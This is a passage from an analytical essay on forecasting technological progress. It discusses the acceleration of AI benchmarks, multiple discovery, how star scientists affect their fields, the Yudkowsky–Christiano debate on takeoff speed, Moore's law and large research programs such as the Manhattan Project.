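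There was strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for a sudden break is weaker than the evidence for acceleration.

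Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would not have recorded this gap as a discontinuity. The faster pace has since added much more, about 16 points over two years.

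AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is a poor test for a field that moves this fast. To meet it, the best score on the index would have to jump by more than 60 points at once. The best score rose by 36 points in the three years and three months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026.

The index also has no natural unit. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. The spacing of scores depends on the assumptions used to combine the tests. If Epoch AI had chosen a scale that stretched the high scores less, the models would rank in the same order but the acceleration would look smaller.

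The length of task that AI systems complete in half of their attempts is easier to interpret, because it is measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, originally estimated that this length doubled about every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's earlier data found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

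METR has too few long tasks to measure the best systems precisely. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, originally ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, a gap of about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. The January update increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Globaia, a science-visualization organization, reports that the record was about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, so METR's trend might not hold for other work.

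### Whether reasoning models explain it

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the break, although the first ones came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated date and just after the end of Epoch AI's range for it. The fitting method may explain some of this gap. Epoch AI required its two trend lines to meet at the break, so a sudden jump in September 2024 would have made the estimated date earlier.

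However, progress in models without reasoning seems to have sped up too. In Epoch AI's latest data, their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to April 2024, and then by 10 points in less than 11 months. The later rate is about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. GPT-4 was well ahead of the trend when it appeared, which makes progress in the first period look slower than it was. Even so, the comparison suggests that something besides reasoning contributed to the acceleration.

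Epoch AI acknowledges that, within the same few months, developers also began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier to use because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less where answers are harder to check.

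The fourth measure, WeirdML, complicates this explanation. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Its answers are also easy to check, so easy checking alone can't be enough to produce an acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

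### Signs of another change in 2026

Epoch AI's latest data show no second acceleration. Reasoning models had improved at a steady rate since September 2024, and no model released between early June and the end of August 2026 set a new record.

By contrast, the combined revenue of leading AI companies has been growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, even if neither company grows faster. A forecaster therefore needs to look at each company's trend separately, as with planes and ships.

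The newest evidence is a report of 5 November 2026 in which METR estimated that progress at one company, Anthropic, had about doubled, according to Globaia. METR's benchmark figures include unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily check them, and METR said the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

### What the experts expected

Experts have underestimated AI progress, much as they underestimated the fall in energy costs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to predict AI results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave about a 25% chance to the results that AI systems achieved by mid-2025, and the superforecasters gave about 10%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

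These errors alone don't show that a trend broke, because people can also underestimate a steady trend. The forecasts predate reasoning models, so the acceleration of 2024 may explain some of the surprise. Measuring how much would require extending the 2022 trends without later data and comparing the results with the experts' forecasts.

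## Whether a breakthrough needs a particular person or group

Several of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection are associated with a particular person. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, for example, and the businessman Cyrus Field raised the money for the first transatlantic cable. Somebody always has to be first, so a forecaster learns very little from the name alone. The forecaster needs to know how much later the result would have come if that person had never existed. If the delay would have been a few months, the forecaster can treat researchers as interchangeable and simply count them, but if it would have been fifty years, the date depended on that person in a way no trend could have shown.

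How long a breakthrough would have been delayed without its inventor matters as much as its size. Suppose an inventor puts her field ten years ahead of its trend, but somebody else would have found the same thing two years later. Without her, the curve would be lower for about two years, but the ten-year jump would still happen, so a forecaster who missed it couldn't blame the error on her genius.

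An ignored discovery shows roughly what would have happened without its discoverer. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns arrived at them again in 1900, so the rest of biology took another 34 years to reach them. Charles Darwin kept natural selection largely to himself for about twenty years, until Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858. Without Darwin, the theory would have appeared at about the same time, but it might have had much less effect. The joint presentation of their work in 1858 attracted little interest. Biologists paid attention only after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* a year later, and it is less clear that Wallace could have written such a book.

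### Discoveries made more than once

The main evidence that individuals are replaceable comes from multiples, which are inventions or discoveries that two or more people made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus and the discovery of oxygen. They reasoned that a large population always contains plenty of able people, so the timing of an invention depends mostly on when its ingredients become available.

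Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that many singletons (discoveries with only one discoverer) would have become multiples if the first discoverer had not published. Scientists who learn that somebody else has solved their problem usually drop it, so their own near-discovery never enters the record.

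Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person or group. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart. So even if someone else would eventually make a discovery, it can come a decade later without its first discoverer.

Merton accepted that geniuses exist, and thought a genius was someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise take several lesser scientists. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who found that at least 32 of his discoveries had also been made independently by a total of 30 other scientists, some as eminent as Hermann von Helmholtz. On this view, others could have made each of Kelvin's discoveries, but it would have taken a few dozen scientists to replace him. Losing someone like him would greatly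 slow a field of sixty researchers but hardly affect a field of ten thousand.

Mark Lemley, a law professor, made a similar case for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He found that almost every important invention he reviewed came from two or more teams at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Thomas Edison's contribution to the light bulb, which others had already built, was a better filament.

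These lists come from searches for multiples, so they can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. They also group different inventions under one label. Ogburn and Thomas's steamboat entry, for example, covers several inventors who built quite different vessels over about 25 years. The first steamboats did little for transport, so a forecaster of shipping costs would want to know who else could have built the first profitable one.

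### What chance alone would produce

Even a perfect list of multiples would not show that discoveries are inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) that chance could produce about as many multiples as historians find. Suppose a large number of researchers each have a small chance of making a given discovery, independently of one another. If the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is $\lambda$, the chance that exactly $k$ people make it follows the Poisson distribution:

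$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for multiples. The table applies these probabilities to 1,000 possible discoveries and compares the results with Merton and Barber's list.

| Independent discoverers | Chance model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton and Barber's list |
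|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not collected |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The totals agree only because 1,000 is a convenient choice, so only the proportions are evidence for the model. The model fits them well up to four discoverers and badly after that, probably because some discoveries are much easier than others, so $\lambda$ varies. With the same average $\lambda$, this variation would also raise the share of discoveries that everyone misses above 37%.

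People could therefore make hundreds of multiple discoveries and still miss more than a third of what they could have found. The lists can't show whether they do miss that many, because no list can include discoveries nobody made. The model also doesn't account for Merton's point about publication. If other researchers were close behind on many singletons, the true $\lambda$ is higher than the estimate from the lists. At a $\lambda$ of 3, people would miss only 5% of possible discoveries and make 80% of them more than once.

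The same reasoning can be put in terms of time, which is more useful to a forecaster. Suppose a field makes a certain discovery at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the expected wait is ten years. If one researcher accounts for a share $s$ of that rate, removing her before the search begins lengthens the expected wait to

$$\frac{10}{1-s}\ \text{years}.$$

When $s$ is 1%, the wait grows by only about five weeks. But if she does make the discovery, the others would still have needed another ten years on average, because in this model their past failures bring them no closer to success. An observer who sees the ten-year gap might conclude that she was a genius, although she was no better than her ninety-nine colleagues. Without someone who accounts for half the rate, the expected wait at the start of the search would be ten years longer, and the gap after that person's discovery would average twenty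 years.

A short gap between discoverers is therefore good evidence that the first one was replaceable, but a long gap is only weak evidence that the first was special. In practice the rate usually rises as new instruments and results become available, so real gaps should be shorter than the model implies.

### When leading scientists die or lose their posts

Deaths provide a better test than lists because they remove particular people at times that depend little on the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a scientist's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

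The loss was greatest for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. Having worked in the same place mattered less. This suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas as well as a helpful colleague. But a 5–8% drop in coauthors' publications doesn't mean that the field advances 5–8% more slowly, because other people may take up the work.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the narrow fields around 452 star life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the stars' former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in those fields, while outsiders who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Since outsiders wrote most of the papers, their extra work made up for the collaborators' decline within about five years. The outsiders also drew on different earlier research, and their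 new papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

The result suggests that a field's rate of progress is easier to forecast than its direction. The fields kept producing papers after their stars died, but different people wrote them and used different ideas. While alive, the stars may also have held some of these newcomers back, though the study found little sign that they did so by controlling journals or grants.

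Neither study directly tests whether breakthroughs need rare people, because the scientists who died had already made the discoveries that made them eminent. The studies show what a field loses when it misses the rest of such a scientist's career, which may be much less than it would have lost if the same person had died at 25.

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, which began in April 1933. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centers, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost none. Waldinger could therefore compare departments whose losses differed widely for reasons unrelated to their research.

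His three studies seem to conflict at first. In *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that when the loss of good professors lowered a department's faculty quality by one standard deviation, a typical difference between departments, its PhD students' chance of later becoming full professors fell by 10 percentage points. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that professors published about as much as before, even after losing outstanding colleagues. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he found that departments that lost 10% of their scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research, and the gap lasted for decades. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings reduced research by only a quarter as much, and the reduction soon disappeared.

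The three results are consistent with each other if leading scientists matter mainly for whom they train and attract. An established professor can carry on without them, but a department that loses its stars recruits weaker successors. Waldinger's 2016 study supports this explanation, because it found that losing stars did more lasting damage than losing other scientists.

Still, these losses were to particular places, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patents by US inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry that the émigrés had joined. An extrapolation of German mathematics from 1932 would have been badly wrong by 1940. A forecast for the whole world would probably have been much less wrong, though nobody can observe what these people would have done together in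 Göttingen.

### Talent measured in advance

Researchers can also study genius by identifying it before it has produced anything. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) followed 4,710 teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point on the 42-point contest was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. A 20-point difference compounds to about 1.7 times the publications and 2.4 times the citations. A gold medalist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten department.

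The competitors were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so differences in talent evidently matter even near the top. This supports the critics who stress the importance of rare people, especially if individual contributions are as heavy-tailed as the improvements discussed earlier can be.

Agarwal and Gaule call the ability of such people "irreplaceable", which goes beyond their evidence. They measured who produces mathematics but didn't test whether someone else would have proved the same theorems a year later. Kelvin would have ranked very high in such a study, even though thirty other people also made his discoveries.

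Another of their results suggests that some potential replacements never get the chance to do research. Competitors from low-income countries later published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than competitors from high-income countries with the same scores. If more competitors from low-income countries became researchers, a field could gain talent faster than its past trend implies. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that talent will keep going unused at about the same rate.

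### Small teams and the disruption index

Perhaps breakthroughs need a particular kind of group instead of a particular person. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each paper by what later authors cited along with it:

$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}.$$

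Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only the references. A paper's score approaches 1 if later authors treat it as a new starting point and stop citing what came before, and is negative if they cite it alongside its predecessors.

As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell steadily, by about 70 percentiles for the average paper and about 30 for the average patent. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, which weakens the explanation that brilliant people simply prefer to work in small groups. Team size seems to matter as well as the person.

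The index has attracted serious criticism, partly because it depends on how many references a paper lists. A paper with $n_i$ of 30, $n_j$ of 10 and $n_k$ of 60 scores 0.2. If it had also cited a few popular references that another 100 papers cite, $n_k$ would rise to 160 and the score would fall to 0.1, although the discovery would be the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*, argue that growing reference lists distort the index and that the reported link with team size does not hold up well once the analysis allows for this.

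Missing data can distort the scores even more. A cited paper whose references are absent from the database gets the maximum disruption score of 1. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of an apparent long-term decline in disruption to such papers. Short pieces by single authors tend to list few references, which could make small teams look more disruptive than they are.

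Even a perfect index wouldn't measure how replaceable a team is, since two small teams could publish the same disruptive idea in the same month. If small teams really are better at starting new directions, a forecaster needs to know whether a field has enough of them that losing any one would make little difference.

### The Wright brothers

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Much of their disagreement depended on whether a small group can find something important that a large field has missed. Yudkowsky had debated the speed of that change with Hanson in 2008, and Christiano had since argued for gradual change, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

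One of Yudkowsky's favorite examples was the Wright brothers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate, explains his argument that they built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than making a failed plane four times larger. He credited their attention to stability and their use of a wind tunnel. Control would be a better word than stability, since their aircraft were unstable and the pilot had to keep correcting them.

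Christiano replied that the first planes had to become much better before they mattered to the economy, which he saw as closely connected to why so few people were working on them. Two bicycle makers could lead the world in a field of little economic value, but as planes improved, an industry grew around them and it became harder for outsiders to disrupt progress.

The history gives some support to each of them. By October 1905 the Wrights had flown 24 miles in a single flight, and nobody else flew that far until the autumn of 1908. This suggests that practical aircraft would have arrived about three years later without them. The true delay might be longer, because European builders had heard about the Wrights' gliders in 1903 and learned from them. Three years is a long lead in a race between inventors, but short compared with the decades it took for flying to become an ordinary way to travel.

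But the field was less neglected than Christiano's account implies. The US War Department had given Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a flying machine. The machine crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights' first flight, which had cost them about $1,000. The Wrights' better understanding of how to control an aircraft was valuable, and Langley's much larger budget didn't make up for lacking it.

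### Secrets and crowded fields

Yudkowsky called such knowledge a secret, a term he took from the investor Peter Thiel for something that people could find out but few know. He thought important secrets persist even where the stakes are high, because investment is often spread too thinly for several teams to try the same approach. Many companies were spending billions on better software when the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016. No other team as large as DeepMind's was trying to build anything like it.

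Christiano argued that it generally takes a lot of work to make an invention valuable, and that larger potential rewards attract more people to do that work. On this view, a group that is large compared with all previous efforts on a problem can therefore make an enormous improvement. A small group might do so by being lucky or much smarter, but this becomes less likely as the field grows.

Christiano used the second claim to explain Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, mostly through the work of individuals and small teams. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five. He ultimately estimated that DeepMind had put Go about ten years ahead of schedule. He didn't count this heavily against his view, because a large laboratory had entered a field in which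 hardly anyone had invested before.

The explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard the theory is to test. Critics asked where one field ends and another begins, since powered flight was uncrowded in 1903 but transport was extremely crowded. After any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly enough to say that few people had been working on it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the debate, suggested a partial remedy of looking at measures that many people are already trying to improve. By that test, cost per mile traveled is a good measure for early aviation, and height flown is a bad one.

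Historical examples hardly help settle the question, because there are so many to choose from that people can reach whatever conclusion they like. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Yudkowsky kept returning to Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, while Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and world output.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did better with predictions. Christiano expected Nvidia to lose its very high markup on AI chips as rivals entered the market. Nvidia's sales have grown enormously since then, so competition has eroded leads in that crowded industry more slowly than he expected. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AIs from two of the largest AI companies reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but the result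 favors his estimate by only about two to one. Because it came from such large companies, it also provides little evidence about small groups with secrets.

### Startups

Startups would have to earn unusually high average returns, after allowing for risk, to show that anyone who looks can find valuable secrets. Small companies regularly beat large ones, and an entire industry exists to invest in them, but a fair test has to count the failures too. If one startup in a hundred returns fifty times its investors' money and the rest return nothing, investors lose half of what they put in.

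Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine 100 startups, with $10 billion between them, searching for ideas. One of them, with $100 million, finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether that counts as a small effort or a large one. Christiano said he'd call it an innovation, because the effort behind it was small.

The chance model gives a better answer. If 100 startups each have an independent 1% chance of finding the idea, there is a 37% chance that none finds it, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that more than one does, which match the figures in Simonton's model. Even if $10 billion were spent on the whole search, it would not be safe to rely on it to find any particular secret. It would take about 300 such startups to cut the chance of missing it to 5%.

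Both men could therefore be right about such a field. If it contains a thousand ideas of similar value, its total progress will be smooth, as Christiano expects, because the misses average out. It will also contain hundreds of undiscovered secrets, as Yudkowsky expects. Their forecasts would differ only if one idea is worth a large share of the total, or if the field cannot advance without it.

### The authors of the transformer

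The transformer is the hardest case for Christiano, because eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, introduced it in a field that was already attracting a lot of money. He had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than quadrupling spending on computing power. From the translation results in the original paper, he estimated that the transformer had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 100 for English-German and 10 for English-French. He accepted that this was evidence against his view.

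Depending on the comparison, the same results can imply anything from no saving to a saving of more than 300-fold. But the later experiments' estimate of a 20- to 50-fold advantage is also well above his fourfold threshold.

Christiano defended his claim as one about a trend. The transformer was a smaller surprise than AlexNet, and he expected later surprises to be smaller still as the field grew. He thought what mattered was the share of progress that comes from unpredictable ideas or small groups rather than from larger budgets and routine improvements.

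None of this shows how long other researchers would have taken to invent the transformer. One participant in the discussion that followed argued that without transformers, researchers would have kept using older networks that stopped improving with size, and the field would have stalled. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what other researchers would have done. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was already a popular addition to those older networks. A month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook had also published a fast translation system without recurrence, the step-by-step processing that made older networks slow to train.

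These near misses suggest that without the Google team, the transformer would have arrived perhaps a year or two later, though that is a guess. The other teams had most of the ingredients but had not shown that a model could rely almost entirely on attention. All eight authors had left Google by 2023, and progress continued there and elsewhere, but this is weaker evidence on whether the breakthrough needed them, because the idea was already public and anyone could use it.

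Events since 2021 give Christiano's trend mixed support. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 3.7, just short of his threshold. Reasoning models probably exceeded it. Matching their nine-month lead on Epoch AI's index through computing power alone would have taken about six times as much computing power, if training budgets and efficiency were still growing at the rates estimated for earlier years.

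OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. DeepSeek may have needed OpenAI's example, since, as Yudkowsky had remarked, it is far easier to do something once somebody else has done it. But in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's release, DeepSeek had already published the training method it later used. Without OpenAI, reasoning models would probably still have arrived within a year or two.

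## How deliberate effort bends a trend

Even if no single researcher is indispensable, research needs funding, and funding can change suddenly. A chart of progress against time doesn't show spending, so anyone who extends the curve is assuming that spending will keep growing as it did.

### The effort behind Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) roughly estimates the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold over the period while chip density kept growing about 35% a year. The average researcher therefore added an eighteenth as much to that growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

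Research increased 8-fold if we count only work closely related to semiconductors, and 26-fold on one of the broader definitions. Intel's research increased 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened without the extra researchers. Forty-three years contain 21.5 doublings. If the research needed rose by the same percentage each time, each doubling took about 14.4% more research than the one before, because $1.144^{21.5}$ is about 18. With effort fixed at its 1971 level, the $n$-th doubling would have taken

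$$2\times1.144^{\,n-1}\ \text{years}.$$

If companies had kept their research at its 1971 level, the tenth doubling of transistor counts would have taken nearly seven years, and there would have been only about ten and a half doublings by 2014. Chips would then have had about 1,400 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about 3 million times. A forecaster who drew a straight line in 1971 would have been right, but only because companies kept increasing their research by about 7% a year.

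Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. A doubling now adds millions of times as many transistors as one did in the early 1970s, so needing more people to achieve it is hardly surprising. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting "harder" to find. But Moore's law is a forecast of doublings, so a forecaster still has to consider who will fund the next one.

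### A forecast that became a schedule

Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The Computer History Museum's page on his forecast, *1965*, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry's engineers felt they had to match the pace it set.

In 1992 the US industry began to write that pace into a "roadmap", a 15-year plan of what each step of chip manufacturing would have to achieve and when. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, recall that the central assumption of the 1994 edition was that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted it, but the planners could not agree on any slower pace. Companies then based their development plans and investments on the roadmap. A shared date is valuable because a new generation of chips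 needs new optics, chemicals and inspection tools at the same time, so a supplier who finishes two years early has no buyers yet.

The planners also made the trend steeper. In 1992 SEMATECH, a research consortium set up by US chip companies and the Defense Department with a budget of $200 million a year, decided to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two. Each generation roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, so the faster schedule gives a 32-fold increase in ten years instead of a 10-fold one. Flamm (2009) reports in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that the next generation arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had predicted, and that the 1997 roadmap made two years the standard. Some in the industry later called for a slower pace to save money, but any company that slowed down alone risked falling behind its rivals.

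It is less clear how much of this the roadmap caused. Flamm, who had helped to make US policy on SEMATECH, also credits stronger competition. In his data, memory chip prices fell about 8% a year in the early 1990s and 48% a year in the late 1990s. But prices also fell faster for thyristors and rectifiers, which control electric power and gain little from smaller transistors. Their yearly decline went from 1% to 13%, so something besides the faster schedule must have been lowering prices.

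Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* argues that Moore's law was inherent in the technology, since solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also improved exponentially, but concedes that the pace might depend on the society. That seems about right, because most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts improved steadily without an industry-wide timetable like the one for chips. Chips would probably have improved exponentially anyway, but the 1992 decision helped determine how fast.

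### From "moonshine" to the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way to do it. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two neutrons, those two could strike two more nuclei, and so on. Eighty such rounds would split about half a kilogram of uranium.

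Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but didn't know which element could sustain one. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't identify the fragments until December 1938, in Berlin, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out within weeks that the nucleus had split. A bigger budget might have brought this discovery forward by as much as four years, or not at all, since Fermi's team had already done the decisive experiment and misinterpreted the result.

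After 1938, the date of the first atomic bomb depended much more on effort. Niels Bohr argued in 1939 that making enough uranium-235 would require turning a whole country into a factory. The US government's first grant for uranium research was about $6,000. In 1942 it began the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, mostly to produce uranium and plutonium. Its managers built plants for several production methods at once instead of waiting to find the best one. They tested a bomb in July 1945, three years after the project began.

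Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission, kept its program small and had no working reactor by the end of the war. The comparison comes close to testing the effect of effort, although Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists and was under heavy bombing.

AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons raised the energy per weight of explosives by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 3,400 times its own weight. The best chemical explosives released less than twice as much energy per tonne as TNT. On a straight-line trend, explosives gained only a fraction of TNT's energy per tonne each year, so a gain of thousands of times that energy equals thousands of years of progress. On a logarithmic scale, the jump is about eleven doublings, which would still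 take over a thousand years at one doubling per century.

The jump was so large because splitting a nucleus releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction. Physicists had known since the 1920s, from the measured masses of atoms, that nuclei held energy on this scale. They could therefore have estimated the size of the jump long before anyone could say when it would come or whether it was possible.

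AI Impacts found no clear initial improvement in the explosive energy that a given amount of money could buy, though it considers the evidence weak. If the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is divided among the three bombs exploded in 1945, each tonne of TNT equivalent cost about $35,000, while TNT itself cost at most a few hundred dollars a tonne. The US government paid far more than any ordinary buyer of explosives would have, so extrapolating from ordinary purchases would not have predicted the bomb.

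### A vaccine in eleven months

In early 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready in 18 months, and US officials suggested 12 to 18 months. Many vaccine researchers thought this was optimistic, because the fastest vaccine developed until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

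The main ideas came before the new money. Moderna, whose vaccine was similar, settled on a design within days of seeing the genome and gave a volunteer the first dose in March, two months before the US government launched its vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed. Both companies used chemically modified RNA that the body tolerates, which researchers had described in 2005. They enclosed it in tiny fat droplets, a method used in a drug approved in 2018. To hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, they used a technique scientists had developed by studying related coronaviruses.

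The money mainly let companies run stages of vaccine development at the same time. A company normally waits for the results of one stage before paying for the next, since most candidates fail. If trials and factory construction each take 18 months, running them together cuts the total from three years to 18 months, but the company risks building a useless factory. Governments took on much of that risk by financing trials and factories or by ordering doses in advance. Earlier vaccines had taken longer partly because companies were willing to take so little risk, so their timetables were a poor guide once governments were paying.

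The epidemic also sped up the trials. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers and reached its final result after 170 of them had fallen ill. Those cases would have taken far longer to accumulate if the disease had been rare.

The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much the earlier research mattered. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities have since spent billions of dollars on the effort, but there is still no approved vaccine.

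### Large programs that missed their aim

In January 1971 President Nixon called for a cure for cancer through the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

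People who compared the effort with the atom bomb overlooked how much was still unknown about cancer. Physicists in 1942 understood what made a chain reaction possible, but biologists in 1971 hadn't yet found that healthy cells carry genes that can cause cancer when they mutate. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed this in 1976. The extra money helped to pay for decades of discoveries, but nobody in 1971 could have worked out how many were needed. Bloom and colleagues find that research on cancer deaths has also become less productive, at roughly the 5% a year they estimate for crop yields.

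In 1976 US planners published several dates for a demonstration fusion reactor, each with its own budget: around 1990 with a maximum effort, around 2005 with a moderate one, and possibly never if funding stayed about where it was. Actual funding later fell below even the lowest of these budgets. The planners may have been far too optimistic about the physics, but the lack of a reactor doesn't prove it, because their dates depended on funding that never came.

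### What wartime factories show

These cases are dramatic but few, and people remember them because of how they ended. The Second World War offers a broader test of whether higher production lowers costs, a question peacetime data can rarely settle. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used US military production in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* because demand depended largely on battlefield needs rather than prices, and because output soared and then fell, making it easier to separate the effects of experience from those of time.

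They estimated

$$\Delta\log c=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta\log Z,$$

where $c$ is the cost of one unit and $Z$ is experience, or cumulative production. The term $\alpha$ is the monthly change that would happen without any new experience, while $\beta$ gives the effect of experience, as in Wright's law.

| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall that followed time |
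|---|---|---|---|
| Labor needed per unit (ships, aircraft and vehicles) | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of over 500 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
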